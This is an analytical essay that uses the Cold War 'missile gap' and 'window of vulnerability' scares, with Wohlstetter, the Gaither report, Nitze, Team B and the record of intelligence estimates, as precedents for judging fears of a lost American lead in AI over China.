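# The missile gap and the window of vulnerability as precedents for fears of a lost AI lead

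## Background: nuclear missiles, deterrence and the two scares in outline

Twice during the Cold War, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was opening a dangerous lead in nuclear missiles. The first scare, the "missile gap", ran from the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 to 1961. The second, the "window of vulnerability", ran from the mid-1970s into the early 1980s. Both contributed to large American arms programmes, and later evidence showed that both had overstated Soviet strength. Today's fear that China is overtaking or catching up with the United States in artificial intelligence is similar, so these two episodes are the obvious precedents to compare it with.

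### Missiles and surprise attack

A bomber takes hours to carry a nuclear weapon from one superpower to the other. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile about 15. In *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, Frank von Hippel (2024) traces the long-running fear of a nuclear Pearl Harbor to these short flight times. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, there was also no defence against missiles once they had been launched.

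Speed alone doesn't make a surprise attack attractive, because a country that destroyed its enemy's cities but left the enemy's weapons intact would have its own cities destroyed in return. Strategists therefore feared a counterforce attack, one aimed at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Here, a first strike means an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mutual deterrence exists when both sides have this capability and each could retaliate so destructively that neither gains by attacking. It depends on the weapons that would survive a first strike, and a country with fewer missiles than its rival can still have plenty that would survive.

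John F. Kennedy, then a senator, tried to put this into a formula. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, proposed that the stalemate would hold as long as

a + c + e ≤ b + d + f

where a is Soviet striking power, c the vulnerability of American retaliatory forces and e the strength of Soviet defences; b is the strength of American defences, d the size of the American retaliatory force, and f the Soviet Union's own vulnerability to destruction. He admitted that this was somewhat oversimplified, and there is no unit in which anyone could add the six things up. But it does show how little of the problem a count of missiles covers. Only a and d have to do with how much each side could fire.

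The United States made its retaliation hard to prevent by spreading its nuclear weapons across long-range bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, known together as the triad. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), bombers carried about half of the force's power to destroy large areas, and submarines carried about half of its warheads. An attack that destroyed every land-based missile would have left most of the warheads and most of the power to destroy large areas.

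The parts also protected one another, because a Soviet attack on both the bombers on their runways and the ICBMs in their silos (underground launch shafts) faced a timing problem, which the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) described. Soviet planners would use submarines close to the American coast against the bombers, because those missiles arrive soonest, but they needed ICBMs to destroy the silos. If they launched everything at once, warheads would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached the silos, and no Soviet leader could be confident that the Americans would not launch their ICBMs in the meantime. If the submarines waited so that everything landed together, the alert bombers would already be in the air, having taken off within moments of the first Soviet ICBM launch. Neither plan would have destroyed the American submarines at sea.

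### How a silo became a target

In the 1960s the land-based part of the triad looked safe even by itself. Engineers rate a silo by its hardness, the blast pressure it can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). The Congressional Budget Office assumed 2,000 psi for the silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. A warhead has to land close to a silo that strong to break it open. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a missile's warheads land.

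The Budget Office's examples show that an attacker needed both accuracy and explosive power. A one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet had less than an even chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo. With a CEP of 600 feet, the chance rose to almost 90 percent. A warhead only as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, with the same 600-foot CEP, had less than a 20 percent chance. Since Soviet warheads were already very large, the argument of the 1970s was mostly about Soviet accuracy.

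A second reason for thinking silos safe was that, when every missile carried one warhead, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. It had to fire at least one missile at each silo, and some would fail or miss. If the two sides had forces of equal size, the attacker would run out of missiles while the other side still had some.

Multiple independently targeted reentry vehicles (MIRVs) reversed that. A MIRVed missile carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so one missile can threaten several silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) quotes a common American assumption of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles deliver 2,100 warheads, or two for every American silo. The Soviet Union would still have had nearly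 1,200 missiles left.

This is also why much of the debate concerned throw weight, the total weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can deliver. A missile with more throw weight can carry more warheads, or heavier ones. The largest Soviet ICBM, the SS-18, could carry eight to ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. In 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces estimated that the Soviet ICBM force had about four times the throw weight of the American one.

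### The two scares, 1957 to 1983

According to the National Archives, Western military officials had already feared a "bomber gap" in the 1950s, believing that the Soviet Union was out-building NATO in nuclear-capable bombers. Photographs from American spy planes later dispelled this fear.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite weighed 184 pounds, much more than any the United States was working on, and the Soviets had tested the first ICBM that same year, according to the State Department's *Sputnik, 1957*. Many Americans concluded from the two events that the Soviets had a working intercontinental missile force, or soon would. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite ended in an explosion on the pad. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exploited these events by boasting about his growing stock of ICBMs. Kennedy used the phrase "missile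 gap" in his Senate speech of August 1958 and campaigned on the theme in the 1960 presidential election, in which he defeated Richard Nixon, vice president in the administration he accused of neglect.

The claim of a missile gap did not survive Kennedy's first year in office. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters that he could find no evidence of a gap. That September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The document is a good example of a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies and notes any dissents. The agencies gave a range, explained what new evidence had changed their view, and projected the size of the force two years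 ahead. In the footnotes, the head of Air Force intelligence disagreed, saying he thought the Soviets already had about 50 launchers. People who wanted a more frightening number than the official one could often find it in such a footnote.

The second scare began with a real Soviet build-up. The superpowers' 1972 arms agreement did not limit MIRVs, which the United States had already fitted to its ICBMs. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 according to Podvig, or 1975 according to the Congressional Budget Office, and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Critics of the CIA thought its analysts were taking this too calmly. In 1976 the agency agreed to let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review the same intelligence. The panel took a darker view of what Soviet missiles could do and what Soviet leaders wanted them for, and its conclusions influenced later NIEs.

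By the end of the decade, the danger was known as the "window of vulnerability". The term referred to the years between the early 1980s, when analysts expected Soviet ICBMs to be able to destroy most American silos, and the mid or late 1980s, when new American missiles would be ready to threaten Soviet silos in turn. The main new missile was the MX, an ICBM with ten warheads. The Pentagon struggled to decide where to put it. One plan, von Hippel recalls, would have shuttled 200 MXs among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special road, but Nevada and Utah refused to accept it.

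In January 1983 President Reagan referred the problem to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft. Its April report accepted that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos, but held that the country had "miscast" the question by insisting that ICBMs be able to survive without help from submarines and bombers. For the long run, the commission recommended a small missile with a single warhead, which would give an attacker less to gain from each hit. In the meantime, it recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, even though their vulnerability had started the debate. Reagan endorsed the plan, with 100 MX missiles, on 19 April, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Soviet archives gave outsiders a direct check on the Soviet missiles' accuracy only after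 the Cold War, and Podvig found that the missiles had been much less accurate than the Americans had estimated.

### What "gap" can mean

People who spoke of a gap in these years were making one or more of three claims, often together: that the rival already had more weapons (a present lead), that it soon would (a coming lead), and that having more would let it coerce or attack (a usable lead). Each claim needs its own evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

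Whether one side is currently ahead should be the easiest question to settle, since it is a matter of counting. The Soviet Union had no lead during the missile gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* states that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union in the years of the alleged gap. The 1970s are harder to judge because the answer depends on what one counts. In 1983, according to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, the Soviet Union had over 5,000 warheads on its ICBMs to about 2,150 American ones, while the United States had about 5,000 warheads on submarines to almost 2,000 Soviet ones.

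Most of the alarm of 1958 to 1960 concerned a future Soviet lead. Kennedy placed the critical years in 1960 to 1964 and said that the Soviets would by then have several times as many missiles as the United States. By the CIA's own later definition, the missile gap compared the American force as then programmed with estimates of the future Soviet force. The comparison was lopsided because Washington knew its own plans but had to guess at the Soviet ones. The Arms Control Association adds that until January 1960 the estimates were of how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, which is a higher number than they were likely to deploy.

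Of the three questions, whether a lead would be usable is the hardest to test, and it made the other two urgent. Kennedy did not think a direct attack was the most likely danger. He expected Soviet leaders to treat their missiles as a shield while they advanced through small wars, subversion and the blackmail of American allies, with each step too minor to be worth a nuclear war. Those who warned of the window of vulnerability said much the same twenty years later. Missile counts alone could not show that this would happen. If the United States could still devastate the Soviet Union after absorbing the worst attack its planners could imagine, extra Soviet missiles might have given no advantage. But coercion works on beliefs, and the President's Commission on Strategic Forces warned that it would become possible if the public or decision-makers merely believed that a Soviet attack could succeed.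 On that view, even a mistaken belief in a gap could do harm, which is a reason to take perceptions seriously and also a reason not to spread alarm on thin evidence.

### The AI counterpart

The same three claims turn up in talk of an AI gap, meaning the distance between the leading American and Chinese models. It is usually given in months: a gap of six months would mean that the best Chinese model now does roughly what the best American one did half a year ago. The most capable models in existence at a given time are called frontier models. They differ from missiles in how they can change hands. A finished AI model consists largely of its model weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in a computer file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough chips, without paying to train it, while the owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. A developer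 can also gain part of a rival model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means putting a great many questions to the rival's model and training another model on the answers. Even with every blueprint of the Minuteman, the Soviet Union would have needed years to build the factories, rocket motors and silos. A thief with a set of weights has a working model, though not the people, chips or methods needed to produce the next one.

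A rival can narrow an AI lead through its own work or by taking what the leader has made. Cold War estimators had little reason to worry about anything much like the second. How far should two scares that overstated Soviet missile strength count against the fear that China is taking or closing the American lead in AI?

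## The case for alarm: why strategists thought a Soviet lead too dangerous to discount

Albert Wohlstetter, who worked at RAND, a research corporation under contract to the Air Force, made the most careful argument for alarm in the late 1950s. He doubted that a country hit first with nuclear weapons could still strike back, and his argument did not rest on a count of missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief that a major war had become all but impossible once both sides had nuclear weapons. He found this belief almost everywhere, from Winston Churchill to the heads of both American parties. Its best-known image was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the cost of its own life, which assumes that a stung scorpion can still sting back.

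Wohlstetter took up the journalist Richard Rovere's example, in which the Soviets had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that attacking would still be folly, because he assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter placed the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the crater itself, and still estimated the odds of one surviving at about one in a million. With a thousand missiles for each bomber and each shot treated as independent, the odds are about that long even if a single missile has less than a 2 percent chance of destroying its target.

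Deterrence depends on which weapons would survive an attack, so matching the rival missile for missile is the wrong goal. One old atomic bomb dropped on an airfield could destroy many modern jets and missiles.

### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter broke retaliation down into six hurdles, and thought that every weapon then available or planned was weak at one or more of them.

1. The force has to operate in peacetime, for years, at a bearable cost and without accidents. Missiles moving about by truck would be hard to hit, but allied governments would not want them on European roads.
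2. It has to survive the attack. Bombers on ground alert deep inside a warning network would do well against Soviet bombers, much less well against ICBMs, and badly against missiles launched from the sea.
3. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. Polaris missile submarines were good at hiding but poor here, because an attacker could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres.
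4. The weapons have to reach Soviet territory. Most American bombers of the early 1960s would need tankers or overseas bases to do so, and overseas bases were the easiest for the Soviets to hit.
5. They have to get past fighters and missile defences, which takes large numbers or a heavy load of decoys. The Minuteman and Polaris missiles were small, so they could carry fewer decoys.
6. They have to destroy their targets in spite of shelters. Wohlstetter reckoned that five half-megaton weapons, missing by two miles on average, could destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Shelters able to resist 100 psi would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it to more than a thousand.

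Because the losses compound, only about a third of a force would do its job if 80 percent got over each of the last five hurdles. A sensible enemy would concentrate on the hurdle where the force was weakest, and he could watch for months before choosing when to attack. Some writers took comfort in the uncertainty, but Wohlstetter answered that they were confusing their own uncertainty with the attacker's. The Soviets would know how many missiles they had and how accurate they were, even if the Americans did not.

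The United States could not solve the problem simply by buying more bombers. A squadron with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a single ICBM costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Wohlstetter estimated that the cost ratio favoured the attacker by about ten to one, even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed. The columnist Joseph Alsop had argued that an attacker would need to hit 400 bomber bases in the NATO countries almost at once. Wohlstetter put the true number at less than a tenth of that, which helps to explain why even a modest Soviet missile force could look threatening.

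Wohlstetter thought that the word "extinction" had stopped people from asking whether any government would take the risk. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders planned well and the Americans planned badly, they might expect to lose fewer than that. They might also come to fear holding back more than attacking if they were losing a war on their borders, facing revolt in Eastern Europe, or expecting an American attack. Deterrence was "a matter of comparative risks", so nobody could call war unlikely without saying what the Soviets' alternatives were.

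In the January 1959 *Foreign Affairs* version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) added that deterrence was feasible "provided we work at it", and that protecting bombers and missiles was far easier than protecting cities. He was also critical of Washington's main public answer to the Soviet rockets, which was to base its own medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in Europe. They stood within easy reach of a Soviet surprise attack, apparently without blast-proof shelters, and crews could not keep them fuelled for long. Wohlstetter thought they appealed to people mainly because they answered Soviet rockets with American ones.

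This argument did not require the Soviets to have more missiles, since a smaller force that struck first could still cripple a larger one that sat in the open. But it did depend on a forecast. Wohlstetter expected a "vast increase" in the attack the Soviets could deliver with little warning, and thought the United States might lack the power to deter at critical moments in the 1960s. How soon the danger would arrive depended on Soviet production, about which he had no special insight.

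### The Gaither report

A government panel had already estimated when the danger would come. In April 1957 the National Security Council ordered a study of how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The panel became known as the Gaither committee, after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, and more than ninety people contributed. It delivered its report to President Eisenhower on 7 November, about five weeks after Sputnik. *The Master of the Game* (Burr and Wampler, 2004) credits a key part in drafting the report to Paul Nitze, a former State Department planner who would also lead the alarm of the 1970s.

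The text, which Congress reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), went well beyond civil defence. The panel concluded that the population's safety depended mainly on the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, and that a surprise attack in a quiet period could catch SAC on the ground. The United States could still make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union, which was also vulnerable to surprise. But by 1959 the Soviets would probably have ICBMs with megaton warheads, while the United States would have neither a comparable force nor any radar warning against missiles. From then until 1961 or 1962, SAC could be "completely vulnerable".

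For SAC, the panel recommended:

- keeping bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes
- spreading them over more airfields, and sheltering a large part of them against blasts of 100 to 200 psi
- building a radar system to detect approaching ICBMs
- raising the first planned force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and of medium-range missiles from 60 to 240
- bringing the Polaris submarines into service sooner.

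These measures would have cost about $19 billion over five years. A second group, chiefly nationwide fallout shelters and stronger air and missile defences, would have cost another $25 billion. In the peak year, the two groups together would have added almost $12 billion to an annual defence budget of $38 billion.

The first three items follow from Wohlstetter's reasoning, because they protect the force that has to strike back. The panel justified the extra missiles differently, as a way to match the expected Soviet ICBMs. Wohlstetter would criticise that way of thinking a year later, although the panel did want most of the new missiles in hardened bases.

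The panel's evidence about the Soviet Union was thin in places, as it partly admitted. It wrote that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and it urged the government to collect better intelligence even at some risk. It was less careful about Soviet aims, reporting that it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that they were expansionist. That wording puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise.

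Eisenhower discounted the report, but its substance leaked to the press and fed demands in Congress for more military spending. When the Joint Committee reprinted it in 1976, the foreword called its view of Soviet capabilities unduly alarmist and noted that the Soviets had probably had fewer than a dozen ICBMs in service in 1957. Nitze objected at a hearing that April, recorded in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). He said the panel had never supposed that the Soviets had any ICBMs in service in 1957. It had expected the first in 1959, and they came in 1960. He added that how quickly the bombers could get warning and go on alert had mattered at least as much. This is a fair defence of the advice about SAC, but a weaker one of the 600 missiles, because the need for those depended on how many missiles the Soviets would build as well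 as when they would start.

### Nitze's scenario

By the mid-1970s the United States had done much of what Wohlstetter asked, with missiles in hardened silos, submarines at sea and bombers on alert. Nitze, who had since served as deputy secretary of defense and as an arms negotiator, argued that the danger had returned in a different form. He made the case in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 and developed it in "Deterring Our Deterrent", published in *Foreign Policy* that winter. The title refers to his fear that the Soviets could make an American president afraid to retaliate.

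The argument began with a calculation, based on throw weight and MIRVs, that a fraction of the Soviet ICBMs could destroy most of the American silos. Such an attack would turn a Soviet lead of roughly 1,400 missiles to 1,050 into one of nearly 1,200 to about 100. Analysts also compared the two sides' "residual potential", the combined throw weight of the launchers left after a first attack. A number of American experts questioned whether this measure was relevant, but Podvig records that US intelligence adopted measures of this kind around 1976 and 1977. Any count confined to ICBMs leaves out the submarines, which Nitze reasoned could not make up for the losses.

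The reason lies in the second step, which *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, reconstructs in the chapter *The Nitze Scenario*. After a Soviet attack that spared American cities as far as possible, the president would still have submarines and bombers to use against Soviet cities, but he would have lost the ICBMs that could strike the Soviet missiles still in their silos. The Soviets might also have already evacuated or sheltered the people in those cities.

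The president must then choose whether to retaliate. If he destroys Soviet cities, the Soviet Union still has enough missiles to destroy American cities. If he gives in, he saves perhaps a hundred million American lives. A rational president might therefore not retaliate, since doing so would avenge those already killed but not protect the survivors. Those who thought deterrence was secure replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint.

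According to the biography, surrender was extraordinarily unlikely but not impossible, which was enough for Nitze's argument. He worried less about the attack than about the years before it. If leaders on both sides could work through the scenario, the Soviets would take more risks in Africa, the Middle East or Berlin, and sooner or later an American president would back down, as Khrushchev had over Cuba in 1962. Nitze's definition of "strategic stability" required not only that nuclear war be unlikely, but also that it be unlikely that either side could use nuclear arms for "decisive pressure" in key areas.

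The case for alarm depended heavily on how many people American retaliation would kill. In July 1976 Nitze told Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, that by the mid-1980s American forces striking back after a Soviet first strike could kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. That would be roughly 12 million people, well below the Soviet losses in the Second World War, and Wohlstetter had already remarked on how well the country recovered from those.

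Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, whom Carter would make secretaries of state and defense, objected at the meeting that the figure was a worst case resting on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. They seem to have been right that these assumptions were the weak point. For the figure to hold, the Soviets would have had to evacuate their cities or shelter the people in them, and the Americans would have had to aim away from the population. A mass evacuation would also be hard to hide, which would make a surprise attack difficult. Nitze could reply that he was describing a crisis already under way. He told Congress that he could imagine the Soviets attacking military targets alone "if they thought war unavoidable", which is a narrower claim than that they might attack without a preceding crisis.

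His remedy followed Wohlstetter's logic. He wanted to move missiles at random among a larger number of cheap shelters, so that an attacker would have to use warheads on empty ones. The plan for the MX missile grew from the same idea.

### The charge of underestimation, and Team B

People who shared Nitze's fears also objected to the official estimates. The Soviet ICBM force had grown enormously since the low estimate of September 1961, and for much of the 1960s American projections of its size were too low. In his 1974 article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Wohlstetter accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment.

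By Nitze's account, the United States chose in the early 1960s to improve its weapons rather than add to their number, and signalled that the Soviets should do the same and stop at parity, but they kept building. He granted that their aim was unclear. They might have meant to overtake the Americans in numbers and then stop, or to gain superiority and perhaps the ability to win a nuclear war.

The low projections deserve weight because they show that American estimators could be too complacent, which anyone who remembers only the missile gap will miss. They don't establish a permanent bias, since the estimates of the late 1950s had been too high and those that followed were too low. The direction of the last mistake was therefore a poor guide to the next, and the record supports a wider margin of doubt on both sides of any estimate.

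Many of the critics opposed détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, and thought the CIA's estimates made it look safer than it was. Conservatives on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a rival assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused in 1975, doubting that an ad hoc group could do better than the whole intelligence community. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment in May 1976. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and a third studied Soviet aims. The second panel influenced later estimates of missile accuracy, while the third is the one now known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B, and Nitze sat on its advisory panel.

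Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) criticised the National Intelligence Estimates for "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders would think as Americans would in their place. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to prevent it, and Team B thought the estimators had attributed this view to Soviet leaders. It also argued that they had relied on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources and neglected "soft" evidence such as Soviet military doctrine. Because they had judged each weapons programme separately, Team B added, they had missed the programmes' combined significance.

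Team B thought Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war "could be fought and won" and were seeking the greatest superiority they could get, with world domination as their final aim. It expected them to act cautiously while the balance of power, which Soviet writers called the "correlation of forces", was against them, and more boldly as it improved. It saw early signs of this in the Soviet threat to intervene in the Middle East in October 1973 and in Soviet support for one side in Angola, and thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. Pipes later argued in the magazine *Commentary* that a country that wanted only to threaten cities did not need missiles both powerful and accurate enough to destroy silos, and the Soviets were building such missiles.

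The warning about mirror-imaging was sound, and the Soviets did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came. But as the political scientist Richard Betts later pointed out, planning to fight as effectively as possible is different from wanting to fight, and there were many signs that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. Pipes's argument has a similar gap, since the United States was also improving its ability to destroy silos, and Americans did not take this as proof that their government wanted war.

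Team B's theory was also hard to test, because almost any Soviet conduct would have fitted it. Taking risks showed confidence, and holding back showed that the Soviets were waiting for the balance to improve. The panel also did not try to work out whether the Soviets could succeed, since it left American forces largely out of its analysis. It did acknowledge some of its limits, writing that it had at most twelve weeks and that its members came from among analysts known to hold a "more somber view" than the official one. Choosing such members made sense for finding out how strong a case for alarm was possible, but the exercise could not settle whether the alarmed or the official view was closer to the truth.

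The findings reached the press shortly after Carter won the election that November. Nitze then helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of national security veterans that pressed for a harder line. Several of its members later worked for Ronald Reagan.

### The argument from unequal errors

Many of those who favoured a build-up also had an argument that did not depend on their being right about the Soviet Union. They reasoned that overestimating the threat would waste money, while underestimating it could lose the country a war or its independence, with no chance to try again. Even a small chance that the pessimists were right therefore justified heavy spending as insurance. Nitze used this argument in his 1976 testimony to defend the spending that followed the Gaither report, which he said was expensive but "a bargain" compared with the calamity it might have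 prevented.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the reasoning is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous Soviet lead is coming. If it comes, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without a US build-up and 2 percent with one. The build-up counts as a loss of 50 units and the catastrophe as a loss of 10,000. The table gives the expected losses, and its last row adds a complication.

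| Policy | Loss if the threat is real | Loss if it is not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No build-up | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Build-up | 250 | 50 | 70 |
| Build-up that adds a 1 percent risk of war if the threat is not real | 250 | 150 | 160 |

In the second row, the build-up is worth buying even though there is a nine in ten chance that the money is wasted. Saying that Nitze's scenario was improbable was therefore never enough to answer him, because he could agree and still have a case for the build-up.

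The third row assumes that overreacting can raise the risk of war as well as cost money. A build-up might frighten the other side into striking first in a crisis, or leave more weapons ready to launch at short notice. If that adds a one percent risk of war in the cases where there was no threat, the build-up becomes the worse choice. With these figures, any added risk above about a third of one percent is enough to make it so.

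A worse catastrophe would not by itself justify the build-up. When the stakes are large enough, the money hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether the build-up lowers the overall risk of war. It lowers that risk by eight percentage points in one case out of ten and raises it in the other nine. If the increase in those nine cases is more than about 0.9 of a percentage point, the build-up makes war more likely overall and is the worse choice, however terrible the war would be. People who stressed how much was at stake were therefore giving a reason to be careful about building up as well as about holding back.

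The argument from unequal errors supports spending on protecting one's own forces more strongly than spending on matching or threatening the enemy's. Alert bombers, hardened silos and hidden submarines make a first strike less rewarding and do little to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, whereas accurate missiles aimed at Soviet silos do threaten it. But protective measures can also be dangerous or look threatening. Wohlstetter himself warned that keeping more armed bombers in the air would raise the risk of accidents, and the foreword to the reprinted Gaither report recalled the objection that a large shelter programme could look like preparation for a nuclear war.

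## The case that the gaps were overestimates: the record of the missile gap

Greg Thielmann, a former diplomat and Senate intelligence staffer, argued in a piece for the Arms Control Association that scares like these recur because Americans who judge a rival's strength keep making the same mistakes. They count what the rival could build instead of what it probably will build, rely on sources that gain from high numbers, and forget that the rival may be exaggerating. He saw the first mistake again in 1998, when the Rumsfeld Commission warned that several countries could deploy ICBMs within five years. CIA veterans who looked back on the missile gap added that analysts gave too little weight to the absence of evidence and expected the Soviets to build at a steady pace. The missile gap is a good test of these explanations because the secret estimates and the actual number of Soviet missiles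 are now public.

### What the agencies estimated

Later accounts disagree about how the estimates began. Thielmann writes that the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, while the Air Force expected 500. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the figure of 500 to a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1957. In his account, the Soviets were expected to reach that number by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if they rushed.

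In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special estimate from December 1957, the agencies expected the Soviets to have their first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The CIA and Air Force intelligence both agreed to this, so the figures of 100 and 500 belonged to the same forecast. By August 1958, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies had moved the first ten to 1959, the 100 to 1960 and the 500 to 1961 or at the latest 1962.

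In February 1960, the agencies still agreed on a forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. By August, they openly disagreed about the range. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the three figures that the rival camps then held for mid-1961. The table compares all the estimates for that date.

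| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected in mid-1961 | Dissents | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | From over 100 to over 500, if built as fast as possible | None on numbers | None in service |
| August 1958 | From over 100 to over 500, if built as fast as possible | None on numbers | None in service |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Army and Navy about 140; Air Force 185 | In service since September 1959; 24 planned for 1960 |
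| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 | 24 planned for 1960 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Army and Navy "a few"; State 75–125; Air Force at least 120 | 65 planned for 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 | 65 planned for 1961 |
| Actual number | 4 | | |

The American plans are the late-1957 plans for the Atlas, the first American ICBM, as Kaplan reports them. The last row comes from an internal history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives four, as did Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst. Thielmann counts two at the end of 1960. By either count, the February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high, and the United States led in deployed ICBMs.

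### From "could" to "would"

In December 1957 the agencies wrote that they had no evidence that the Soviets were planning a force of 500 missiles. It was a number they had "selected arbitrarily" to see whether the Soviet economy could bear the cost. Fifty special trains carrying ten missiles each would have cost the equivalent of about $2.5 billion, and fifty underground sites able to withstand 100 psi about $3.5 billion. Either was well within Soviet means. In 1958 the agencies added a footnote saying the numbers measured Soviet capacity and were not an estimate of probable stockpiles.

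Thielmann is therefore right that people later mistook a study of capacity for a forecast, but the estimators' own wording encouraged the mistake. On the opening page of the 1957 paper, they wrote that the Soviets would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and a note on that page defined "substantial" as 500 missiles, so the two statements together amounted to a forecast. Kaplan suspects that the number came from the bomber scare, when the agencies had expected about 500 Soviet bombers, and that Air Force intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". That would fit the estimators' own use of the word "arbitrarily", though it is hard to prove.

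When officials corrected the mistake, the correction looked like a trick. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. A week later Lyndon Johnson, who chaired both of the Senate bodies holding the hearing, demanded that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, explain why the "yardstick" had changed.

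The senators had some reason to be suspicious, since intentions are harder to observe than factories. The February 1960 estimate rested partly on a calculation of how many missiles the Soviets would need to strike American bomber bases and missile sites. The agencies reckoned that severe damage to the bases and to unprotected missile sites would take 400 to 500 missiles on launchers. They thought even this would not prevent retaliation, and that Soviet leaders would therefore settle for fewer. The head of Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", so he forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963. Both he and the agencies derived their missile numbers from a theory of what the Soviets wanted. Changing the basis of the estimate lowered the forecast, but what the agencies now called probable was still mostly guesswork.

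### What a blank photograph proves

American intelligence knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but very little else about the missile program. According to David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, it learned about the tests from intercepted radio traffic, a large radar in Turkey, Germans who had worked on Soviet missiles, and the U-2 spy plane, which flew over the ICBM test range in August 1957. Missile bases were harder to find than a fixed test range because they could have been almost anywhere along the Soviet railways, and the U-2 had covered only part of the rail network.

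Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the NIEs, admitted how little the analysts had to go on. In February 1961 he dictated a briefing note for the CIA director, which survives as an unpublished draft in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He thought the analysts stood on "reasonably firm ground" on development and testing, but the evidence on production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the country could not answer. That is understandable, since military planners needed some figure to work with. But by then the agencies had been producing figures for more than three years, and most of the people who quoted them did not know how weak the figures were.

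The same file contains a November 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates as a Soviet specialist. He wrote that the NIEs had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. One reason was that the estimators had decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none.

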